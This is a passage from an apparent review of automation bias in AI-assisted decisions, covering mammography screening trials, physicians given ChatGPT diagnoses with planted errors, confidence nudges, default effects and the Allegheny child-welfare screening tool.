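With the AI, accuracy was 58 percentage points lower on the photographs with wrong advice than on the others. But 26 of those points were there before anyone saw the advice, because the three photographs were harder. The wrong advice itself lowered accuracy by 16 points. (The gain from right advice may be smaller than the table suggests, since the study's counts of individual answers give 78% for the first row and 70% overall.)

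For the inexperienced radiologists, the corresponding gap was 60 points, and it can't be divided up in the same way. How much harm the wrong suggestions did is unknown, but they almost certainly did some. Radiologists who classified four in five of the other images correctly would be unlikely to get only one in five of the images with wrong suggestions right on their own.

The AI in the experiment was invented, which also limits what the results mean for clinics. A real system's mistakes depend on how it works. It might miss faint tumours that radiologists also tend to miss, or flag harmless marks that they can easily dismiss. Invented mistakes may not resemble these, so radiologists might follow them more or less often than real ones.

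The other is the error rate. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the second set. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) considers this far above the rate for systems in clinical use. A lower rate would give radiologists fewer chances to be misled, but it could also make each mistake more dangerous, because a radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct ratings has little reason to doubt the next one. The readings also had no consequences for patients, so the radiologists may have checked less carefully than they would at work.

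### Computer-aided detection and the MASAI trial

Computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, goes back to the 1980s. The Radiological Society of North America notes that several studies found it could impair radiologists' performance. False marks can lead radiologists to call healthy women back for tests, and an area without a mark can look safer than it is.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study that measured the second problem with AI prompts. Ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without the prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The additional missed cancers are omission errors. The readings without AI provide the baseline that the BI-RADS experiment lacked, but the sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

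The best evidence from real screening comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two reading procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each woman's images without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the other procedure:

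1. An AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid these marks until the radiologist turned them on, which the instructions said to do at the end of the reading.
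4. The radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled round.

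| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. It did not establish a decrease, although the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported fewer missed cancers.

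The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 might have been found in a later screening round anyway, so AI only led to earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, so the women were treated unnecessarily (overdiagnosis). The types of cancer found give mixed evidence of overdiagnosis. Each group had three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, but the AI group had 100 low-grade invasive cancers, compared with 67 in the control group. None of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

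The AI placed 655 examinations in its top category, where the instructions made recall the default, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the actual 1,110. The radiologists clearly looked for reasons to disagree with the AI, but we can't say how often they were right to do so without knowing how many of the women they didn't recall had cancer.

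### How a programme can gain while some patients lose

The BI-RADS experiment examined what happens when a rating is wrong, while MASAI measured the result across all ratings, right and wrong. If the AI gives wrong advice in a share *e* of cases, right advice raises accuracy by *g*, and wrong advice lowers it by *h*, then

overall change = (1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *h*

Suppose that 1,000 women with cancer attend screening, and the AI flags 900 of the cancers and misses 100. If its flags raise radiologists' sensitivity by 10 percentage points, they find 90 more of the flagged cancers. If their sensitivity on the cancers the AI misses falls from 71% to 39%, as in the eye-tracking study, they miss 32 that they would have found without the AI. The programme still finds 58 more cancers overall. With these changes in sensitivity, the losses would outweigh the gains only if the AI missed more than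 about 24% of cancers.

MASAI cannot show whether there were such losses, because each woman's images went through only one procedure. The results for lobular cancer, which is often subtle on a mammogram, might hint at them. Radiologists found 31 lobular cancers with AI and 40 without, although they found more of most other types with AI. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that does not support the idea that the AI gives lobular cancers low scores.

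The trial also changed the number of readers. If the AI gave a cancer a low score, only one radiologist saw the images, and that radiologist knew the score. Under the standard procedure, a second radiologist would have had a chance to notice the cancer.

### When the reader sees the advice

A radiologist can see the AI's rating before looking at the image, while looking at it, or after making a judgement. The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information. A radiologist who has already read "low risk" may search the image less thoroughly or interpret a faint shadow as normal tissue.

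A second opinion helps most when the radiologist and the AI miss different things, as with a two-person cockpit crew. It becomes less useful as the AI's influence on the radiologist grows, because the two are then more likely to miss the same things.

One solution is to keep the AI's answer from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result. A case with an AI score above a threshold went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining separate human and AI judgements instead of giving people the AI's answer as advice.

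The designers of MASAI wanted the score to influence radiologists, an effect they called a "beneficial bias". A low score should make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and a high score should make them search harder. This reasoning is sound if the scores are accurate, since the same shadow is more likely to be cancer in a high-risk examination. Hernström and colleagues note that two earlier studies that used AI in other ways, in Sweden and Hungary, found only 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading, compared with 29% in MASAI. They suggest that early access to AI information may explain part of the difference, though the software also differed.

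A commit-first design is a compromise in which the reviewer records a judgement, sees the aid's answer and can then revise. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested one with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Some saw the AI's answers with the X-ray, while the others gave provisional answers before seeing the AI's.

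Radiologists who committed to a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their provisional answers. Committing first therefore reduced commission errors but increased under-reliance. Because this AI was more accurate than the radiologists, agreeing with it more often was a slight advantage overall. The advantage was small because radiologists who saw the AI's answers immediately also followed its mistakes. The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings.

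Committing first did not take longer, which surprised the researchers. Both groups had to answer the same questions, and the commit-first group spent little effort on revising. But the commit-first radiologists found the AI less useful, and they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. That could be a serious drawback in a clinic, where a disagreement is a good reason to get a second opinion.

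Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied a wider group of designs called cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an answer. Some ask for the person's judgement first, while others show the AI's answer only on request or after a delay. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did, but people tended to perform better with the systems they liked and trusted less. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the reviewers who most need help may gain the least.

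Other results are less consistent. Fogliato and colleagues cite two experiments with lay participants who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. This improved predictions only marginally in one and made no detectable difference in the other, which was their own earlier study. They also cite evidence that some forcing designs take more time, so the result with the dog X-rays may not apply to a design that makes every reviewer wait.

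Recording an answer first does not protect people from bad advice either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and radiography students judged X-rays of arms and hands before seeing a real AI's output. The system had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. Most kinds of feedback made the participants more accurate, but not when the AI was wrong. People in the eardrum study had also answered every question before seeing the advice, yet they abandoned 54% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them.

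When reviewers record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's rating, their answers also show how accurate they are without it. A hospital can then see from its own records which answers the AI improved and which it made worse.

### Pathologists, dermatologists and brain scans

The strength of the effect varies a lot between studies. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI. The AI reduced their average error by about 2.4 percentage points. It helped less with judging whether a sample had the 25% tumour cells that laboratories need for one kind of DNA test. The experts moved 67 of their 560 AI-assisted estimates across this threshold to agree with the AI, which corrected 29 wrong answers and made 38 correct ones wrong.

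In the final estimates, the pathologist's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. With these weights, a pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would settle on about 29%, above the threshold. A ten-second countdown raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. Among estimates that the AI had wrongly moved across the threshold, the countdown also raised the average error from 19 points to 28, though each average covers only 19 cases.

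These weights may overstate the anchoring, because a pathologist who judges the image better the second time will move towards a fairly accurate AI's estimate even without being influenced by it.

Dermatologists relied on AI much less in a 2025 experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They classified 24 cases alone and then again with AI advice, and their accuracy rose only from 63% to 65%. Correct advice raised it by 3 points, and incorrect advice lowered it by 7.

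Wrong advice may look more persuasive here than right advice because it had more opportunities to change the result. It could make wrong the 63% or so of answers that were correct at first, while right advice could improve only the other 37%. Each kind of advice changed roughly one in ten of the answers it could have changed, a much smaller share than the 54% in the eardrum study. The dermatologists were working in their own specialty, whereas most of the people who judged the eardrums were trainees or students.

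False AI marks influenced less experienced readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers looking for aneurysms (bulging arteries) on brain scans. When the AI marked something harmless as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. With only 30 readings per group, these figures are imprecise. The dermatology experiment found no significant difference between early-career and established doctors in how much the AI improved their accuracy.

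A radiologist who changes a rating after seeing the AI's may still be using their own judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave reasons for revising their ratings of mammograms. Sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often they had trusted it over their own judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Radiologists can check an overlooked area on the image once the AI points it out, but they have to find the evidence themselves when it gives only a rating, as they do with a written diagnosis from a language model.

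## Doctors given ChatGPT's suggested diagnoses

ChatGPT is a large language model, an AI system that generates text in response to a request. It can give a doctor a diagnosis in fluent prose, along with the findings that support it and the tests to order next, whereas an AI rating of a mammogram is usually a single number or category. Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Experiments have instead measured how much worse doctors do when a language model's advice is wrong, and whether warnings or explanations help.

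### A trial with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation, conventional references, or both.

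The researchers offered error-free recommendations to a randomly chosen half of the physicians. For the other half, they planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

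Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The reasoning score covered the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the next steps. The choice of the most likely diagnosis earned 18 points for the best answer and 9 for a reasonable alternative, while the other items earned at most one point each.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
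|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the first difference is 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The spread of the marks implies that hardly anyone received half marks, so the second row is close to the share of cases in which physicians chose the best diagnosis. The physicians with error-free advice were right in about 120 of 132 cases, and the others in about 100.

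These scores combine the faulty cases with three others, on which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole difference came from the faulty cases and was twice as large there, at about 28 points for the reasoning score and 37 for the top diagnosis. This rough estimate would be too high if physicians who caught one planted error then began to distrust sound advice as well.

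About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. The errors could mislead only those who read them, so the loss on the faulty cases among physicians who looked at the advice works out to about 40 points (28 divided by 0.7).

In the trial, 20 hours of training did not prevent these losses. The trial can't show whether the training reduced them, because no untrained physicians took part. In Skitka's flight experiments, students who learned about commission errors followed fewer wrong prompts than other students, so training may help without being sufficient.

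### Wrong advice from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object that the result shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A doctor who reads a false statement in a textbook or hears it from a trusted colleague may also reach the wrong diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias.

The trial did not test this objection, because all the planted errors appeared in ChatGPT's recommendations. Testing it would have required a third group that saw the same errors under a colleague's name. An equal fall in that group's scores would have meant that the source did not matter, while a smaller fall would have meant that some of the loss was due to the physicians' trust in ChatGPT.

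The right remedy depends on why doctors accept ChatGPT's wrong diagnoses. Lessons about the weaknesses of language models should help doctors who trust ChatGPT because it is a computer, but those who would believe any well-written recommendation need an easier way to check its content.

A physician who compared a wrong recommendation with the case, looked up the disease and was still persuaded did weigh the evidence, so by definition the mistake would not be automation bias. But that physician would get the same score as one who copied the answer without thinking.

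The trial also had no group working without AI, so it is unclear whether wrong advice was worse than no advice. Two other trials had such a group, but their results differ too much to settle the question. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial by the same team, physicians in Pakistan scored 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% when they also had a language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison among 50 physicians in the United States. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 74% without the model and 76% with it.

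In the trial with planted errors, physicians' estimated score on the faulty cases is about 57% (84.9 minus 28). If they would have scored 42.6% on their own, even the faulty recommendations raised their scores, perhaps because some of the findings and next steps were still useful. If they would have scored 74%, the faulty recommendations lowered their scores by about 17 points. The 42.6% figure is the closer comparison because it comes from the same country and team, but those cases may have been easier or harder.

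The two trials also provide evidence of under-reliance. In both, the language model alone scored higher than the physicians who could consult it. Those physicians would have scored higher on average by copying its answers, though they could not have known that at the time.

### Accuracy anchors and confidence colours

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up trial, tested whether information about the model's reliability would help. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the recommendations for both groups contained planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two additions, which Lahore University of Management Sciences describes in the trial's registration.

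The first was an accuracy anchor, a line at the top of the panel that gave ChatGPT's diagnostic accuracy on standard medical datasets. Its purpose was to remind physicians that the model makes mistakes. The second was a confidence signal for each recommendation. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined its colour:

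- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above the benchmark but below 100%.
- Green meant that it was 100%.

If ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% produce a red signal because they average 85%. Green requires complete confidence from all three models, so it was probably rare, and many sound recommendations may have been orange. Oddly, if a later version of ChatGPT reached a benchmark accuracy of 97%, a recommendation with an average rating of 95% would turn from orange to red.

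Physicians who saw the anchor and the colours scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports this as an overall result for all six cases, without separating the faulty cases from the sound ones. If the whole gain came from the faulty cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points, roughly half the loss estimated from the first trial. If the warnings also made physicians doubt sound advice and lowered their scores on the sound cases by 3 points, the gain on the faulty cases must have been about 18 points.

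The overall score also does not show which addition helped. The anchor was the same for every case, so it could make physicians more cautious in general but could not indicate which recommendations needed more caution. If physicians became better at telling faulty recommendations from sound ones, the colours are the more likely reason.

Wrong diagnoses were also easier to flag with colours in this study than they would be in a hospital. The three models were rating errors that the researchers had planted, whereas in ordinary use they would be rating ChatGPT's own. GPT-5.1 was one of the three, and the other two might share some of its errors, so a wrong diagnosis could appear in orange or green.

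In an example with invented figures, physicians reject 40 of 100 wrong recommendations when there are no colours. With colours, they reject 70% of those marked red, but they relax when they see another colour and reject only 20% of the other wrong ones.

| | 80 of 100 errors marked red | 20 of 100 errors marked red |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected among those marked red | 56 | 14 |
| Rejected among the others | 4 | 16 |
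| Total rejected | 60 | 30 |

If the colours identify 80 of the errors, physicians catch 20 more than they would without colours. They catch ten fewer if the colours identify only 20, and the same number if the colours identify 40.

Red signals would also be less reliable in practice than in the trial, where half the recommendations were wrong. Suppose that a signal turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In the trial, about 89% of red signals would mark a real error. If ChatGPT were wrong in only 10% of cases, the figure would be about 47%, and physicians might learn to ignore red signals, as they ignore many drug alerts.

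Still, a rating of each recommendation gives physicians information that a general request for caution does not. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan judged whether to trust an AI's output in each case. They judged correctly 61.5% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Their diagnoses were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for ten physicians who did not make this judgement. The difference was not statistically significant, and a study this small could have missed a modest benefit.

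### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors might also discover an AI's mistakes by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

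The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label, so the drug's true effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so its effectiveness was zero.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% |
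| Experiment 1: judged effectiveness (true value 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: judged effectiveness (true value 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians treated more of the patients whom the AI had labelled highly sensitive, and at the end they still believed that the drug worked better for those patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that a drug with no effect worked.

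The first experiment made the AI's mistake hard to see. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 14 of the others. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right, although the difference came entirely from treating one group more often. On average, the physicians also left only about three of the patients labelled highly sensitive untreated, so they had few to compare with the treated ones.

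That explanation does not fit the second experiment, where both groups recovered at the same rate whatever the physicians did. Yet the gap between the two judgements was slightly larger, at about 20 points. Some physicians may have answered with the recovery rate among treated patients, which was 70%, without comparing it with the rate among untreated patients. This would explain why they thought a useless drug worked, but not why they thought it worked better for one group.

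Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the classification may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. They also had no information about how well the AI had been tested, so they may have assumed it was reliable. These reasons could justify following the labels at first, but they are a weaker defence of judgements the physicians made after seeing the results for 60 patients.

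Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection also applies here. The same researchers had found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, in a study that did not attribute the classification to an AI. People may therefore trust a label regardless of who supplies it. But no group of physicians saw the same labels from a human source, so the experiments do not show whether mentioning AI made a difference.

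Such a mistake is even harder to notice in a hospital, where patients differ in many other ways and outcomes may take months to appear. To check the AI's groupings, someone must compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but a doctor who follows the AI closely will have few untreated patients in one group and few treated patients in the other.

### Explanations in an autism study

If doctors learn of mistakes too slowly from outcomes, software can instead show them the reasons for each recommendation. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that underlines descriptions of behaviour in a child's records, links them to the official criteria for autism and suggests a decision. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of them still in training, each reviewed two cases with the software and two without, and decided whether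 to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

| | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Software suggested the right answer | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |
| Software suggested the wrong answer | 4 of 10 (40.0%) |
| No software | 28 of 42 (66.7%) |

The clinicians did worse when the software was wrong, but when it was right they did no better than without it. The result is difficult to interpret because the software was wrong about only two children, whose cases may have been harder. The notes for one of them, called River in the study, mistakenly still contained a sentence saying that the child had autism, while the software suggested the opposite. Two of the six clinicians who used the software reached the right decision about River, compared with three of the six who did not use it.

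When the software was wrong, trainees were right in none of four decisions and fully trained clinicians were right in four of six. When it was right, trainees were right in 11 of 16 decisions and trained clinicians in 9 of 16. This could mean that trainees relied on the software too much and trained clinicians too little, but there were too few decisions to establish this.

Clinicians were no less confident when the software was wrong than when it was right. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.40 when it was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. The underlined sentences gave them a quick way to check the software's suggestion, but apparently did not make them less sure of a wrong one. Clinicians may also be more likely to overlook a behaviour that the software fails to underline, like an unmarked area on a mammogram.

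### Which explanations help

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which predictions from a systematically biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When explanations accompanied such predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

A language model can explain its answer in words, which may make the answer easier for doctors to assess. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with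 short comments, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | Accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 points higher (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 2.5 points higher (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points higher | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was itself correct, and for the list they refer to the first diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists find and correct the model's errors. It may have done so compared with the list. But radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong diagnoses about as rarely as the step-by-step group, so better error detection does not explain why the step-by-step group outperformed them.

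Part of the reason is that the formats changed the model's answers. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and in 13 when it gave a list, counting only the first entry. Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often when they came with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists shown this reasoning remained ahead after statistically adjusting for whether the advice was correct, so more accurate answers were probably not the only cause.

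The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list seem complete, and connect this to the research on fault trees. One of their examples fits that explanation well. A woman had a tumour in one eye and signs of cancer elsewhere in her body. GPT-4's list gave five diagnoses but omitted the correct one, melanoma of the eye. GPT-4 did name the melanoma when it reasoned step by step about the same patient.

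However, the radiologists did not see the same wrong diagnoses in each format. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list and in four with step-by-step reasoning. The list's additional wrong diagnoses may have been easier to believe, whatever the format. A fairer test would present the same wrong diagnoses with different explanations.

Reviews of other research also report mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes two studies in which adding explanations or integrating the AI more closely with clinicians' work did not change how much they relied on it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also notes that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check independently. An explanation can make checking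 easier if it points to a particular finding on a scan, but a persuasive argument alone gives the doctor no new way to test the diagnosis.

Timing may also matter. Xu, a researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reports that physicians deferred more strongly to a language model's explanations when they saw them first. Having physicians record their own judgment before seeing the explanations would avoid this.

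## When doing nothing decides the case: child-welfare calls and insurance claims

The doctors in the ChatGPT trials had to write their own diagnosis, whether or not they read the advice. In other jobs, the software's recommendation takes effect unless the reviewer steps in, so doing nothing also decides the case. Reviewers can respond to this kind of default very differently. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff rejected about a third of the recommendations that a computer had marked as mandatory. At the American health insurer Cigna, doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds signing each of the software's denials.

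### Why people follow defaults

There are three common explanations for why people keep a preselected option. Switching to another option takes effort, such as opening a menu or typing a reason. People may also read the default as advice from whoever designed the choice. Or they may treat the preselected option as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, people chose an option about 27 percentage points more often when it was the default. The size of the effect varied a great deal. It was clearly positive in 46 sets and not statistically significant in ten, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the option.

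Defaults had larger effects in studies where they seemed to be a recommendation or the status quo. The effort needed to reject the default made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because two raters had to judge from the descriptions how far each explanation applied, and few of the experiments made rejecting the default really difficult. Real systems sometimes make it difficult, as when Chile replaced the opt-out tick box for organ donation with a requirement for a notarised statement.

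Researchers also disagree about how much unpublished studies distort this kind of average. A 2022 meta-analysis of nudges, which include defaults and other changes to how a choice is presented, found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Two reanalyses that corrected for unpublished results put the average close to zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that these corrections assume effects are spread symmetrically around their average, and so infer many unpublished negative results that may not exist. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that missing studies had inflated their average for defaults, though they warned that their test is unreliable when results vary this much. The 27-point average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any one default.

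Time seems to be one reason for the variation. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes four experiments in which defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly. When people had longer to decide, the default's advantage was trivial or absent. The paper also cites an experiment on organ donation in which 82% agreed to donate when donating was the default and 42% when it was not. When people had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. Almost the whole difference between the two defaults came from people who would have agreed to donate if they had had to choose.

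Defaults in medical ordering software have had both large and small effects. Mehta, Fanaroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, studied a large American health system that made 90 days the default length for prescriptions of cholesterol-lowering statins. The share of prescriptions written for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. The increase was 20.3 percentage points after adjusting for the trend in a thyroid medicine whose default had not changed.

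*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at 36 clinics and emergency departments in New York. At half the sites, the software filled in ten tablets by default for each new opioid prescription. The usual software had mostly filled in 30 or left the field blank. The share of prescriptions for ten tablets or fewer rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the sites with the new default than at the others.

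The difference between the two defaults' effects is even larger when each is measured as a share of the largest possible change. Before the statin default, 29.3% of prescriptions were not for 90 days, so the increase of 20.3 points was about 69% of the possible change. At the sites with the new opioid default, 61.7% of prescriptions had been for more than ten tablets, so the change of 7.6 points was about 12% of what was possible. Doctors probably have little reason to object to a longer supply of a medicine patients take for years, but may have a definite view about how much pain relief someone needs after an injury. The statin study was not randomised, so some of its larger effect could have other causes.

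### How the Allegheny score works

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a telephone line for reports that a child may be at risk. State law requires the county to investigate certain reports, such as those alleging abuse. The county can choose to investigate or close the others, which include many reports of neglect. Its human services department, which runs the line, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff make these choices (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

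According to Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, staff handle a discretionary call in this order:

1. A caseworker takes the call, looks up the family in the county's records, and recommends whether to investigate.
2. The caseworker runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20.
3. A supervisor reads the report and the score, and makes the decision.

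The caseworker makes a judgment before seeing the score, a commit-first design like the one tested with X-rays of dogs. The supervisor lacks this protection because they receive the score together with the report.

The first version of the tool, in use from August 2016 to November 2018, used two statistical models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county closed the case. The other estimated the chance that the child would be in foster care within two years if the county investigated. Both drew on records such as earlier child-welfare cases, criminal history and use of public mental health services. The tool scored every child in the family with both models and showed staff only the highest score.

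If any child scored 18 or more on the foster-care model, the screen marked the call as a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should investigate. Investigation was the default for these families, because a caseworker could not close such a call and a supervisor could do so only after documenting the reasons.

Each point on the scale covers 5% of cases, so scores of 18 to 20 should mark about 15% of children. Yet 29.3% of the children in discretionary calls had the mandatory label. One likely reason is that a single high-scoring child was enough to label the whole family. Large families would then reach the threshold more often, even if their children were at no greater risk than an only child.

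The second version, introduced in November 2018, also labels some calls as low risk, and the county closes them unless a supervisor overrides the label.

### When the scores were wrong

For more than a year after the launch, staff saw some incorrect scores because database queries sometimes returned zero when a family did have a history in the records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with those staff had seen.

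| Discretionary calls after the launch | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls | about 45% |
| Calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Staff followed the label less often when it was wrong, although departing from it took the same effort either way. They still investigated more than half of the mislabelled families. This doesn't show how many of those investigations the label caused, because most of the errors were small and many of the families would have had fairly high scores anyway.

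The label did change decisions overall. After the tool was introduced, the county investigated 71% of the calls that a correct score would have marked as mandatory, up from 58% before. The 13-point increase is about half the average effect of defaults in yes-or-no choices, and its calculation includes some calls where the fault had hidden the label.

Staff were better at correcting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Scores that were too high made a clear difference to investigation rates only at the top of the scale.

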